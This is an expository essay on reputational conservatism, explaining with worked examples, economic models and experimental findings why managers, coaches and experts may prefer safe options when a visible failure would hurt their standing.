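# Why decision-makers prefer safe choices: the reputational cost of visible failure

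## The claim that safe choices protect reputations

People who decide on behalf of others sometimes turn down the option that would do better on average, because its failure would damage their own standing. Critics have said this of football coaches, fund managers, company executives and drug regulators. Economists call the person who decides the agent, and the person or body they decide for the principal. The principal can reward or dismiss the agent. An agent with career concerns cares how present choices and results will affect their later employment, pay or standing.

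Suppose a manager must choose between two projects. The safe one yields 50 for certain. The bold one yields 100 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, so its expected value, the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 60. The firm should normally prefer the bold project. But a success would raise the manager's standing with the board by 1 point and a failure would lower it by 2, while the safe project would leave it unchanged. The bold project would therefore change the manager's standing by an average of (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 2) = −0.2. The manager picks the safe project, and the firm gives up 10 in expected value.

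The general rule takes two lines. Let p be the probability of success, G the standing an agent gains from success and L the standing lost through failure. An agent who cares only about standing accepts the bold option when pG − (1 − p)L is at least zero, which rearranges to:

p ≥ L / (G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 2, the manager needs a chance of success of at least L/(G + L), or two thirds. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) defines the firm's threshold in the same form, with money in place of standing. Compared with a guaranteed 50, the bold project gains or loses the firm 50, so the firm needs only an even chance. The two therefore disagree only about projects whose chance of success is between one half and two thirds. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) derives the manager's threshold and adds any bonus for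 success to the denominator. A bonus that the manager valued at 1 point would lower the threshold to 2/4, the same as the firm's.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the manager "cares only about standing". The bold project earns the firm an extra 10 on average, so a manager who valued each unit of the firm's money at more than a fiftieth of a point of standing would accept it. Reputation distorts the choice only when it matters a lot to the agent compared with whatever share they have in the result.

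"Safe" also has two meanings. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) distinguishes choices that are safe in their material results from choices that are safe for the expert's reputation, and a choice can be safe in one sense but not the other. A conventional choice is what most people in the same position would do, which may not be the option with the least variable outcome. *A Theory of Managerial Conservatism Arising From Private Information About Job Performance* (Stratton, 2026) gives an investment example of each kind of safety. A manager who wants to reveal little about his or her ability can buy bonds instead of shares, or buy the shares that other managers are buying, even if those shares are volatile. A bold choice is an unconventional one whose failure would be visible and traceable to the person who made it.

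### Three asymmetries

A reputational asymmetry exists when a failed bold choice harms a decision-maker's reputation more than a successful one helps it, or more than a failed conventional choice harms it. Writers often blend these two comparisons with a separate idea about what observers can see.

The worked example depends on the penalty for failure being larger than the reward for success. Stratton shows how this difference can arise in pay. An employer sees how well a manager performs, but rival employers do not. After a bad year, the employer will no longer pay the old wage, so the manager takes a cut or leaves for a worse job. After a good year, the manager is worth more to the employer but has no better offer to bargain with, because rivals do not know about the good year. Wages therefore fall one for one with expected output, but rise by only the manager's bargaining share of any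 increase. If that share is one half, cuts are twice the size of rises, which gives the example's two-to-one ratio. Even a manager who does not dislike risk itself would then avoid it.

Observers who penalize a failure twice as much as they reward a success need not be unfair. Suppose that the bold projects managers put forward succeed two times in three. The board expects success, so it learns less from a success than from a failure. If a success raises a manager's standing by 1 and a failure lowers it by 2, the changes cancel out over many projects (2/3 × 1 = 1/3 × 2), and a manager exactly as confident as the average expects no loss. Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, shows that career concerns alone do not generally produce caution when successes and failures are equally visible and the safe option reveals nothing about ability. But a manager who privately puts the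 chance of success at 0.6 expects to lose 0.2 (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2), because the board cannot see that estimate and applies the average. Lukyanov and colleagues trace the distortion to this difference between the average adviser and the one who is only barely willing to recommend the project, and they distinguish it from the simpler idea that failure hurts more than success helps.

Failing unconventionally can also damage a reputation more than failing conventionally, which can make managers cautious even where success and failure carry equal weight. Suppose a manager must choose between a conventional project that succeeds 50% of the time and a bold one, with the same payoffs, that succeeds 60% of the time. Any success earns the manager 1 point of reputation. A bold failure loses 1 point, while a conventional failure loses none because everyone else failed too. The expected gain is 0.2 points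 from the bold project and 0.5 from the conventional one, so the manager chooses the conventional project.

One reason observers might forgive managers who follow the crowd is that such managers are easier to judge. Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, points out that firms following an industry standard share much of their luck, so the market can compare their managers with one another and discount that luck. The market has no such close comparison for an innovator. In Zwiebel's model, most managers may refuse an innovation even when it is at least as likely as the standard to reach any given level of performance. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, reach a related conclusion about reputational herding, in which managers protect their reputations by imitating the investments of others and ignoring substantive information of their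 own. They find that this happens under certain circumstances.

The remaining asymmetry concerns visibility. If the manager in the original example had taken the safe 50, nobody would have learned whether the bold project would have paid 100. If the board could find out, and deducted more than a third of a point for each missed success, the manager would do better to accept the bold project. Lukyanov and colleagues observe that a failed recommendation leaves a record with the adviser's name on it, while nobody observes the value lost when an adviser never proposes a project. This matters even if the adviser is unbiased and not averse to risk. The distinction goes back to the French economist Frédéric Bastiat, whose 1850 essay *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen* contrasted a policy's immediate effects with the later ones that a good economist must foresee. A forgone gain is even harder to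 hold against anyone, because it may never emerge at all.

Marginal Revolution's *Do football teams punt too much?*, a short post on an economics blog, applies Bastiat's distinction between the seen and the unseen to fourth down in American football, when a coach can kick the ball away (punt) or keep attacking and risk losing it where it is. When a coach punts, nobody sees the attempt that might have succeeded. The post then turns to pay, noting that a coach wants to keep the job, whereas a star player captures more of the reward for success. This second point concerns G and L rather than what spectators see, and a coach could face either problem without the other.

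### Keynes on investors

The idea is much older than these models. In chapter 12 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes explains why skilled professionals do not correct the errors of ignorant investors. He argues that most of them try to guess what the market will pay in three months or a year, not what an investment will yield over its life. He then considers the objection that an investor who ignored the crowd and bought on long-term prospects would make large profits. He grants that such investors exist but lists the obstacles they face. The work is harder and riskier, people want quick results, and an investor who plans to hold through short-term price swings needs larger reserves and less borrowed money.

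The last obstacle Keynes describes is criticism from other people. Where committees, boards or banks manage the funds, he argues, the long-term investor receives the most criticism, because most people see long-term investing as eccentric and rash. Success only confirms their belief that the investor is rash, and they show little mercy if the investor fails in the short run, which Keynes thought very likely. He concludes that, according to worldly wisdom, it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

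Taken literally, this claim is stronger than any of the asymmetries above, since it ranks a conventional failure over a bold success. If success adds nothing to an agent's standing, G is zero and the threshold L/(G + L) rises to 1, so the agent will take a risky option only if it is certain to succeed. Stratton's managers do gain something from success. Keynes's remark about mercy is closer to what later economists modelled. He offers the whole passage as an observation about the world of finance, without data. In a footnote that also bears on visibility, he adds that investment trusts and insurers that frequently revalue their holdings at market prices may come to pay too much attention to short-term fluctuations.

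Chambers and Dimson (2012), in *Keynes the Stock Market Investor*, report that when Keynes chaired the National Mutual, a life insurer, other board members frequently challenged his views, whereas King's College, Cambridge, gave him a free hand with part of its endowment. He needed that freedom, because in the five years to August 1930 the college portfolio fell 40.3% behind an index of British shares. The college left him in charge, he changed his method in the early 1930s, and from 1922 to 1946 the portfolio returned an average of 15.97% a year against 10.37% for the index. One investor's record at two very different institutions cannot show whether less patient overseers would have stopped him in 1930.

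### What the explanation has to establish

The claim explains a real decision only if three things are true, each of which needs separate evidence: the decision-maker gave up value by choosing the safe option, observers punish failed bold choices more heavily than failed safe ones, and the decision-maker chose the safe option to avoid that punishment.

Whether an agent gave up value depends on what the principal wants. A sports team wants to win, so analysts of fourth-down decisions use win probability, a team's estimated chance of winning from a given game situation, rather than points. In a company, the answer can depend on whether one counts value to lenders or to shareholders. *Managerial Conservatism, Project Choice, and Debt* (Hirshleifer and Thakor, 1992) shows that concern for reputation leads managers to prefer relatively safe projects, which suits the firm's lenders. This can also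 benefit shareholders, because it counteracts the temptation to gamble at the lenders' expense.

Punishment is hard to measure because a board that dismisses a manager after a failure may have learned something real about the manager's ability. Testing the explanation requires comparing agents who made equally good decisions and differed only in the result, or in how conventional the choice was. Some of the penalty may come from outcome bias, which means giving a result more weight than it deserves as evidence of the decision's quality. In the worked example, a sound decision fails four times in ten, and a board with outcome bias would mark the manager down each time by more than the failure warranted.

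Concern for reputation can explain a safe choice even when observers would not punish failure, because the decision-maker may wrongly expect them to. Even when observers do punish failure, reputation does not explain the choice if the decision-maker would have made it with nobody watching.

An agent might choose the safe option for several other reasons. The simplest is that the agent has misjudged the odds. In that case, giving the agent accurate figures in private should change the choice, whereas an agent who fears blame will stick with the safe option until the observers have seen the figures too.

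Ordinary risk aversion is a dislike of variable results, whether or not anyone is watching. In *Measuring Investment Distortions when Risk-Averse Managers Decide Whether to Undertake Risky Projects*, Parrino, Poteshman and Weisbach (2002) calibrate a model to data from public companies and find that risk-averse managers paid in equity prefer safe projects to risky ones. Risk aversion can be distinguished from concern for reputation when the conventional option is the more variable one, since a risk-averse agent should then reject it and a reputation-minded one should still choose it. Stratton argues that risk aversion can explain why managers are more cautious than the diversified owners of a large firm, but does not easily explain why firms become more cautious as they grow, because the owners of small firms also depend heavily on one business.

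Narrow framing means treating each decision in isolation, even though it belongs to a long series over which luck tends to even out. In the example, a single bold project fails 40% of the time, but a hundred independent bold projects have about a 97% chance of beating a hundred safe ones in total. If narrow framing causes the preference for safe choices, an agent who sets a policy for the whole series should choose boldly, even if observers still judge each result separately.

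Lastly, the agent may have private information. A coach knows which player is limping, and an outside analyst may not. The apparent loss of value should then shrink once the estimate includes what the agent knew. Some of the apparent loss may also be purely statistical. The highest of many noisy estimates tend to be too high, so a rejected project that looked excellent on paper may have been mediocre.

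The reputational account predicts that caution should rise and fall with L. An agent who expects dismissal anyway has little standing left to lose and should take chances that a secure colleague would refuse, a pattern known as gambling for resurrection. Agents protected by tenure or severance pay should also be bolder, and *Why do experts give simple advice?* notes that such protection can lead to more efficient behaviour. The prediction is less clear for eminent agents. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which a high reputation softens the penalty for a bad outcome and makes decision-makers less likely to herd. Lukyanov and Vlasova find instead that agents with higher reputations are more cautious if a visible failure becomes sufficiently more damaging as reputation rises.

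## Models in which concern for reputation favours the safe choice

The examples so far relied on assumptions about how much a success or failure would change a manager's reputation. Economists usually derive these changes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The derivation supports the idea of the cautious manager less than one might expect.

Suppose half of all managers are able, and neither the board nor the managers know which half. Able managers succeed at a bold project with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.4. A manager's reputation is the board's estimate of the probability that the manager is able, and it starts at 0.5. Out of 100 managers who try the project, 60 succeed (40 able, 20 not) and 40 fail (10 able, 30 not). Success raises a manager's reputation to 40/60, or 0.67, and failure lowers it to 10/40, or 0.25.

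Failure lowers the manager's reputation one and a half times as much as success raises it. But success is also one and a half times as likely, so the average reputation afterwards is (0.6 × 0.67) + (0.4 × 0.25) = 0.5, the same as before. Other numbers would give the same result, because a board that expected its estimate to rise on average should already have raised it. A manager who wants only the highest average reputation therefore has no reason to avoid the project. Since uncertainty about reputation does not create caution by itself, a model of reputational caution needs a further assumption.

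### The threat of dismissal

The simplest addition is a rule that the board dismisses any manager whose reputation is below a threshold, say 0.4. A replacement has an even chance of being able, but a board that finds searching costly may wait until its estimate of the current manager falls some way below 0.5. A manager at 0.5 runs a 40% risk of dismissal by choosing the bold project, and no risk by choosing a safe one that reveals nothing about ability. A manager who starts at 0.3 is certain to be dismissed after choosing the safe project, but has a 52% chance of keeping the job with the bold one.

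| Reputation before | Chance of success | Reputation after success | Reputation after failure | Keeps the job after a safe choice | Keeps the job after a bold choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48% | 0.33 | 0.08 | No | Never |
| 0.3 | 52% | 0.46 | 0.13 | No | 52% of the time |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.25 | Yes | 60% of the time |
| 0.8 | 72% | 0.89 | 0.57 | Yes | Always |

The same rule therefore makes the manager at 0.5 cautious and leads the manager at 0.3 to gamble for resurrection. Over a single decision, it gives the manager at 0.8 no reason for caution, because anyone with a reputation above two thirds would survive a failure. If that manager looks further ahead, caution might still make sense, because a first failure would lower the reputation to 0.57 and a second would lower it to 0.31. A manager with a reputation below one quarter would not be saved even by a success.

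Both the cautious manager and the gambler can harm the firm. Suppose the safe project yields 50, and the bold one yields 90 if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. Under the manager at 0.5, the bold project is worth 54 on average (0.6 × 90), so the firm should want it, but the manager refuses. Under the manager at 0.3, it is worth only 46.8 (0.52 × 90), but the manager accepts. Coaches at risk of dismissal are therefore a useful test case, because a theory of general timidity would not predict that they take more chances than their secure colleagues.

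The example also assumes that the safe project reveals nothing about ability. If both projects were equally informative, the manager at 0.5 would face the same risk of dismissal with either one.

### Career concerns and risk aversion

The economist Bengt Holmström founded the modern study of career concerns with *Managerial Incentive Problems: A Dynamic Perspective*, which first appeared in 1982 and was published in a journal in 1999. Its better-known half concerns effort, where concern for reputation does some good. In the model, output is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and employers see only the total. They pay for estimated ability, so managers work hard to raise the total. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so hard work does not make managers look more able than they are, but slacking would make them look less able. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive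 Problems"*, corrects some mathematical errors in this part and finds that the results remain qualitatively the same.

*Managers as Administrators* (Dasgupta and Sarafidis, 2005) summarises an argument about investment by managers who do not know their own ability. A manager who does nothing keeps his or her present reputation. Investing gives the employer a chance to learn about the manager, which may raise or lower that reputation but on average leaves it unchanged. A risk-averse manager therefore does nothing, even when the investment is likely to be profitable.

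In the Bayesian example, concern for reputation favours the safe choice even without any threat of dismissal. If the manager's satisfaction is the square root of reputation, each gain in reputation adds less satisfaction than the one before. Keeping a reputation of 0.5 then gives a satisfaction of 0.71, while the bold project gives an average of 0.69. The manager would decline the project however much the firm stood to earn, because the manager's satisfaction depends only on reputation.

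Reputation and ordinary risk aversion, which the previous section treated as rival explanations, overlap in Holmström's model. The manager dislikes variable results, but the results he cares about are changes in other people's opinion of him. If the employer could learn nothing about his ability from the project, he would have no objection to it. Researchers can therefore separate the two explanations by varying what observers can learn while holding the material risk constant.

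Holmström also shows that a manager who is not averse to risk can make the wrong choice if they know the project's chance of success but cannot prove it. The manager in the previous section was in that position, putting the chance at 0.6 while the board assumed two thirds.

### Managers who know their own ability

Now suppose that managers know their own ability exactly, whereas so far they have known no more about it than the board does. Suppose also that the board still expects both able and less able managers to try the bold project. An able manager who tries it can expect a reputation of 0.58, and a less able one 0.42, compared with 0.5 for playing safe. Less able managers would therefore do better to play safe. But if only able managers tried the project, trying it would prove ability, and less able managers would want to try it too.

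Dasgupta and Sarafidis model managers who are administrators, such as university deans and senior civil servants. These administrators know whether their organisation's problem is trivial or complex, and their ability affects only how well they carry out complex changes. Ideally, they would all make small changes when the problem is trivial and large ones when it is complex, but Dasgupta and Sarafidis prove that concern for reputation rules this out. If administrators never randomise, they all end up doing the same thing whatever the problem. They may all avoid reorganising, but they may equally all carry out large reorganisations, even when these are unnecessary. The model is therefore a much stronger argument that concern for reputation leads to conformity than that it leads to caution.

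Caution is more likely when outsiders can see how much risk each manager takes. Suppose that some moderate level of risk gives the best average result, and that at any given level able managers average 10 points more than others. If luck moves results by up to 4 points either way, outsiders can tell from a single result which kind of manager produced it, but if luck moves them by up to 40, they can tell very little. Able managers therefore prefer low risk, because it lets their ability show. Less able managers would prefer high risk, which hides their lack of ability, but taking more risk than able managers would give them away, so they choose low risk too. Both groups then take less risk than would maximise the average result. Managers as a whole don't benefit from this, because any reputation one group gains is lost by the other.

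I would not lean too heavily on this argument, which has a gap in it.

Managers could also settle on the most profitable level of risk, or even on some higher levels, if outsiders thought badly of anyone who departed from the chosen level. Caution follows only if able managers coordinate on the pattern that suits them best. It also depends on whether outsiders can see the risks managers take. When outsiders see only results and have no strong view of the manager beforehand, able managers still choose low risk, but the others choose high risk, hoping that a lucky result will pass for skill.

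### Safety in numbers

The models above leave out other managers, although Keynes's remark was about failing alongside others. Scharfstein and Stein consider two managers who decide in turn whether to make the same kind of investment. Each receives a private signal, good or bad, about whether it will make money. Able managers' signals are informative and other managers' signals are noise, but managers don't know whether they are able. Both care only about their reputation for ability in the labour market.

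The model depends on the assumption that able managers tend to make the same mistakes, because they are looking at the same evidence. In the extreme case, two able managers always receive the same signal, while the other managers' signals are random. Among 16 pairs of managers drawn from a population that is half able, 4 pairs consist of two able managers, who never disagree. Half of the other 12 pairs disagree, and the second manager is able in only 2 of those 6. A second manager who openly contradicts the first is therefore judged to have a one-third chance of being able, while one who copies the first whatever the signal is still judged to have a one-half chance. If the investment then fails, the two share the blame, since able managers might both have been misled.

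*Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) shows that reputational herding does not generally need this assumption. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that it did because they also assumed that a manager's signal carries no information about the manager's ability. In the symmetric version of the model, this second assumption holds only if the investment is equally likely to be good or bad at the outset.

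Suppose instead that an investment has a 55% chance of being good, and that able managers' mistakes are unrelated, so managers who fail together cannot share the blame. The first manager invests, which reveals a good signal. The second has a bad signal. The two signals cancel out, leaving the chance at 55%, so a second manager who wants to be proved right should invest. If a good investment earns 100 and a bad one loses 150, copying the first manager loses the firm 12.5 on average.

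The correction makes the theory more general but harder to test. If herding required shared mistakes, researchers could check whether it occurs only in industries where managers face common shocks. Ottaviani and Sørensen find shared blame necessary for herding only when managers know something about their own ability. With half of managers able and able managers' signals right 80% of the time, their formulas imply that managers will contradict a predecessor if they privately put their own chance of being able above about 55%. If able managers all make the same mistakes, the threshold rises to 67%, so a manager at 60% would copy the predecessor instead.

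Zwiebel combines safety in numbers with the threat of dismissal. When managers follow the industry standard, the market can compare them more closely. This protects a competent manager from being dismissed for bad luck, but it exposes a very weak one. The weakest managers therefore have reason to innovate. So do the strongest, who are unlikely to be dismissed even if the market judges them imprecisely. Managers of average ability keep to the standard, even when the innovation is better. This pattern is close to the one in the table of reputations above, although here the managers know more about their ability than the market does.

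The same motive may affect when managers admit a failure. Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev argue that managers may keep a failed project going until a shock hits the whole industry, so they can abandon it while good projects are closing too. If so, a wave of closures could reflect failures managers had known about for some time.

### Why respected experts may demand more evidence

A high reputation could make an expert bolder, since there is more to spare, or more cautious, since there is more to lose. Lukyanov and Vlasova work out when caution prevails. In their model, an expert privately assesses a risky option and recommends either that or a safe one. The organisation always accepts safe advice and is more likely to accept risky advice from experts with higher reputations. If the risky option goes ahead, everyone sees the outcome. The expert does best by recommending the risky option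 only if its chance of success is at least L/(G + L), the threshold from the previous section.

The cutoff rises with reputation if the loss from failure grows relative to the gain from success. The Bayesian example meets this condition. At a reputation of 0.5, success raises reputation by 0.17 and failure lowers it by 0.25, so the cutoff is 0.6. At 0.8, success raises it by only 0.09 and failure lowers it by 0.23, so the cutoff is 0.72. Success adds less at 0.8 because the board expects more of respected managers and so learns little from their successes. Only the less respected manager would recommend a project with a 65% chance of success.

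A bonus for success can offset the effect because it adds to the denominator. To bring the cutoff down to one half, the bonus must equal the difference between L and G, which is 0.08 units of reputation for the manager at 0.5 and 0.14 for the one at 0.8. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that each bonus above zero corresponds to exactly one rate of risky recommendations, so in principle an organisation could set the bonus to get the rate it wants. In practice it would need to know how much the expert values reputation and how good the available projects are, and firms have to design their bonus schemes without that knowledge. Stronger career concerns raise the cutoff only when there is a bonus, because they make the bonus smaller relative to reputation. Without one, doubling the importance of reputation doubles both G and L and leaves the cutoff unchanged.

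The effect of stricter approval is less settled. In the 2025 version of the paper, rejected advice leaves the expert's reputation unchanged, so stricter approval makes gains and losses rarer in the same proportion and does not change the cutoff. In the February 2026 revision, Lukyanov and Vlasova conclude that stricter approval raises the cutoff. The difference seems to come from the revised payoff formula, which gives the expert no reputational payoff at all when the organisation rejects risky advice. The earlier assumption is easier to defend, since an adviser does not lose their whole reputation when their advice is rejected.

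The paper acknowledges limits to its main result. Respected experts take more risks if success is more revealing at high reputations, and in the revised version caution is guaranteed to rise with reputation only above some level. Over a career, unknown experts may take risks to build a record and become cautious once they have one. The model also treats a safe recommendation as neutral. If observers took it as a sign that the expert had nothing better to offer, playing safe would also hurt the expert's reputation.

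Failure might reveal more about highly respected experts partly because of how people carry out their advice. In *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), a risky recommendation succeeds only if conditions are favourable and someone works to make it succeed. People work harder for an expert they trust. A patient may follow a respected surgeon's instructions more carefully, for example, which makes a bad outcome harder to blame on the patient. The model implies that respected experts recommend risky options less often but succeed more often when they do. However, their higher success rate would be weak evidence of caution, because other people's extra effort would produce it even if the experts were no more selective than anyone else.

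### Models that predict boldness

Concern for reputation can also push people towards bold choices, and not only when they are about to lose their jobs. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who wants to look like a fast learner. A manager with reliable information should depart further from the accepted view than one with unreliable information. If a new report points to a change of 10, for example, the first might sensibly move by 8 and the second by 2. Because a large move therefore suggests ability, managers early in a project exaggerate what they know.

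Later the incentive reverses. A manager who had good information from the start should need only small corrections, so a large change of course suggests that the earlier decisions were poor, and managers become reluctant to respond to new information. Prendergast and Stole obtain both results from learning about competence alone, without the risk aversion in Holmström's model or the threat of dismissal in Zwiebel's. Their old-timers are conservative in that they stick to their past choices, which may have been bold.

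Managers may also contradict other people to look able. Brett Trueman showed in 1994 that forecasters who know something about their ability have a reason to set themselves apart, and Christopher Avery and Judith Chevalier extended the idea in 1999. A confident manager can risk disagreeing with a predecessor, so disagreement becomes a sign of confidence. Some managers with little confidence then disagree as well, even when they would do better to follow. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this "antiherding" and point out that it is as inefficient as herding, since some managers rely too much on their own information rather than too little.

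These models are consistent with the idea that reputation causes caution, but they change what would count as evidence for it. If concern for reputation can lead a manager to choose either boldly or cautiously, we cannot predict which way managers will err just from knowing that they care about their reputations. We also need to know what the manager knows about his or her own ability, what observers can see, and how close the manager is to losing the job.

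### Opposing predictions

Imitation is poor evidence of reputational herding, because people have good reasons to copy one another even when nobody is judging them. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, describe investors who decide in turn, each with a private signal and a view of what earlier investors did. Once those who have invested outnumber those who have declined by two, the next investor should invest regardless of their own signal. Everyone after that is in the same position, so later signals don't affect anyone's decision. Economists call this an informational cascade. If each signal is right 55% of the time, the cascade settles on the wrong choice 43.4% of the time, barely better than the 45% error rate of a single investor following their own signal.

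Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, note that even a small piece of public news can overturn a long-standing cascade, because everyone understands that the cascade rests on little information. This fragility does not identify the cause of the herding, because reputational herding can work in much the same way when people's mistakes are unrelated. A better test is to compare people who invest their own money with people who invest for others. Both can fall into a cascade, but only the second group has an employer or clients to impress. Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that data on holdings and prices alone cannot separate the causes of herding, and that investors may also act alike because they are responding to the same public information.

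Successful agents can also be cautious for reasons unrelated to reputation. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) shows that a firm that evaluates innovations with some error should reject any that look only slightly better than its current methods. Suppose innovations are worth 30 on average, and half of the variation in their estimated values is error. An innovation that looks worth 60 is then probably worth about 45. A firm whose current methods yield 40 should adopt it, but a more successful firm whose methods yield 50 should not. The successful firm looks more conservative, as Lukyanov and Vlasova would predict of a respected expert, but concern for reputation plays no part in its decision.

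The reputational models also disagree with one another about who should be cautious:

| Agents | One prediction | The opposing prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Highly regarded | Demand more evidence before taking a risk, if failure costs them enough (Lukyanov and Vlasova) | Innovate more than average managers, because they are in little danger (Zwiebel) |
| In danger of dismissal | Gamble, because playing safe will not save them | Copy the caution of able agents, if observers can see how much risk they take |
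| Early in their careers | Copy others, because they know little about their own ability (Avery and Chevalier) | Exaggerate their own information, to look like fast learners (Prendergast and Stole) |
| Experienced | Contradict others, to show confidence (Avery and Chevalier) | Refuse to change course, to avoid admitting earlier errors (Prendergast and Stole) |

Some of these disagreements are easier to settle than others. Stock analysts publish frequent forecasts and their job changes are public, so researchers can compare young analysts with experienced ones and see what happened to those whose forecasts differed from the consensus. Testing whether a high reputation itself causes caution is harder, because organisations accept more advice from respected experts and may also give them different problems. Lukyanov and Vlasova therefore suggest looking for cases in which something unrelated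 to ability, such as a rota, decides who gives the advice. Job security is perhaps the most promising subject to study, because misjudging the odds or having a fixed dislike of risk would not lead the same person to take more chances as dismissal came closer.

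## Experiments on how people judge failed risks

The models above describe what a rational board should conclude when a bold project fails. Psychologists and economists have measured what people do conclude, usually by describing a decision to them, varying the choice or the result, and asking for their judgment. Several findings support the idea that observers judge failed bold choices harshly, but the most direct test mostly contradicts it.

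### Employees who took a risk and employees who declined it

Fisk and Overton (2020), in *Bold or reckless?*, recruited 322 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant read about two employees who had the same chance to take a risk at work by making a suggestion at a meeting, changing a procedure or leading a new initiative. One employee took the risk and the other did not. The risk-taker succeeded in half of the stories and failed in the rest. Participants then divided 100 percentage points between the two employees to show who was more likely to be laid off, be promoted or go on a training course for future leaders. A score of 50% means taking the risk made no difference.

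| Risk-taker's share of the odds | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff | 27.4% | 54.5% |
| Promotion | 79.0% | 55.7% |
| Leadership training | 78.8% | 65.1% |

Participants expected failure to make a layoff slightly more likely. But they thought the failed risk-taker was more likely to be promoted than the colleague who had not taken the risk, and they expected no significant difference in bonuses.

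These figures imply a very low threshold for taking risks. If each percentage point away from 50 counts as a unit of standing, an employee who worried only about layoffs would gain 22.6 from a success and lose 4.5 from a failure, which puts the threshold L/(G + L) at 17%. This employee would be too bold for a firm that needed an even chance of success. An employee who cared only about promotion would have no threshold, because even failure would improve their standing.

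A second study, with 555 participants, repeated the questions and added ratings of each employee's character from 0 to 100. The largest difference was in agency, or how much a person seems to take the initiative. Employees who declined the risk scored 29.5. Failed risk-takers scored 42.9 points more, almost as much as successful ones, who scored 47.8 more. Foolishness was the trait that counted against failed risk-takers, whom participants rated 8.9 points more foolish than employees who declined. They rated successful risk-takers 13.8 points less foolish than those who declined. In Fisk and Overton's statistical model, perceived agency accounts for 96% of the link between failed risk-taking and promotion. But the same participants rated both agency and promotion, so the model cannot show that one caused the other.

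Of the 322 participants in the first study, 188 had made hiring decisions at work. This group also favoured the failed risk-taker, with 56.8% choosing that person for promotion and 63.8% for training. Their answers weaken the objection that people filling in online surveys do not run companies. A stronger objection is that participants were predicting the careers of invented people and lost nothing by being wrong.

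The answers also depended on the type of failure. A poor suggestion at a meeting did not increase the expected chance of a layoff in either study, and in the second it reduced the risk-taker's share to 42.8%. Failing as the leader of an initiative raised the share to 60.8% in the first study and 57.1% in the second, and the advantage in promotion disappeared. Even so, the threshold for an employee worried about layoffs would be only 33% on the first study's figures and 19% on the second's. Failures that lose a championship or harm patients are far more serious than any of these, and people in American workplaces openly admire speaking up, innovating and leading.

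The design also made caution unusually visible. Participants knew that the other employee had turned the opportunity down, and they thought that employee indecisive. An adviser who never proposes a project leaves no record of having turned one down. None of the stories included an employee who failed while doing what everyone else was doing. The results are therefore good evidence against the idea that failure always hurts a reputation more than success helps it, but they do not test Keynes's idea that it is better to fail doing what everyone else does.

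### Outcome bias

Participants thought risk-takers who failed were more foolish than those who succeeded, though the result depended partly on chance. This may be reasonable if the failure suggests that the risk-taker had overlooked something. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether people judge a decision by its result even when the result gives no new information about the decision. They told observers everything the decision-maker had known, including the odds.

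In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. The researchers asked the last eight students whether the result should affect their ratings. Seven said it should not, but their ratings still favored decisions that turned out well.

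Twenty students is a very small sample, and each saw both versions of the story. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 participants, each of whom saw only one version, and published their main predictions beforehand. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. The original gap was about half that size, but the two are hard to compare because the designs differ.

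Other participants read that the patient had made the decision himself. They rated the decision 1.76 after a success and 0.90 after a failure. The physician therefore earned no more credit than the patient after a success, but lost more after a failure. Anyone who decides for other people might face the same asymmetry. But it may be specific to medicine, because 45 of the 352 people who read about the physician raised ethical concerns, compared with 3 of the 353 who read about the patient.

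Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether most people would have gone ahead with the operation. Agreement averaged 4.04 out of 5 after a success and 3.78 after a failure. The difference is small, but it suggests that a choice can look less conventional once it has failed. Decision-makers who choose the conventional option for protection therefore cannot be sure that observers will still see it as conventional if it fails.

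Outcome bias alone does not explain caution, because observers who blame people too much for bad luck may also praise them too much for good luck, and the two could cancel out. Neither study included participants who judged the decision without knowing the result, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether failure lowers an opinion more than success raises it. To find out, we need to know what the same observers think of the safe choice.

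### How observers rate the safe choice

Baron and Hershey provide this comparison in an experiment on gambles, though they designed it for another purpose. Forty students rated the thinking of a man who could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, worth $240 on average. Ratings ran from −30 to 30, and the students always learned how the gamble had turned out, even if the man had declined it. In another pair of options, neither prize was certain.

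| The man's choice | Rating if the riskier option won | Rating if it lost |
|---|---|---|
| $200 for certain | 9.3 | 15.1 |
| 80% chance of $300 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| 25% chance of $200 (which he won) | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 20% chance of $300 | 12.6 | 5.2 |

In the first pair, the students preferred the man who took the $200, even when the gamble would have paid off. Someone who wanted only to impress them would take the $200, giving up $40 on average, because he could expect a rating of 10.5 for the safe choice and 4.7 for the gamble. The reputational explanation predicts this behaviour, which here comes from the students' own preference for certainty. In the second pair, the students rated the man who took the bigger risk and lost about as highly as the man who took the smaller risk and won. A failed risk hurt a man's rating only when he could have had a sure thing instead. The men were choosing for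 themselves, however, and the students might have valued certainty less in someone who managed money for them.

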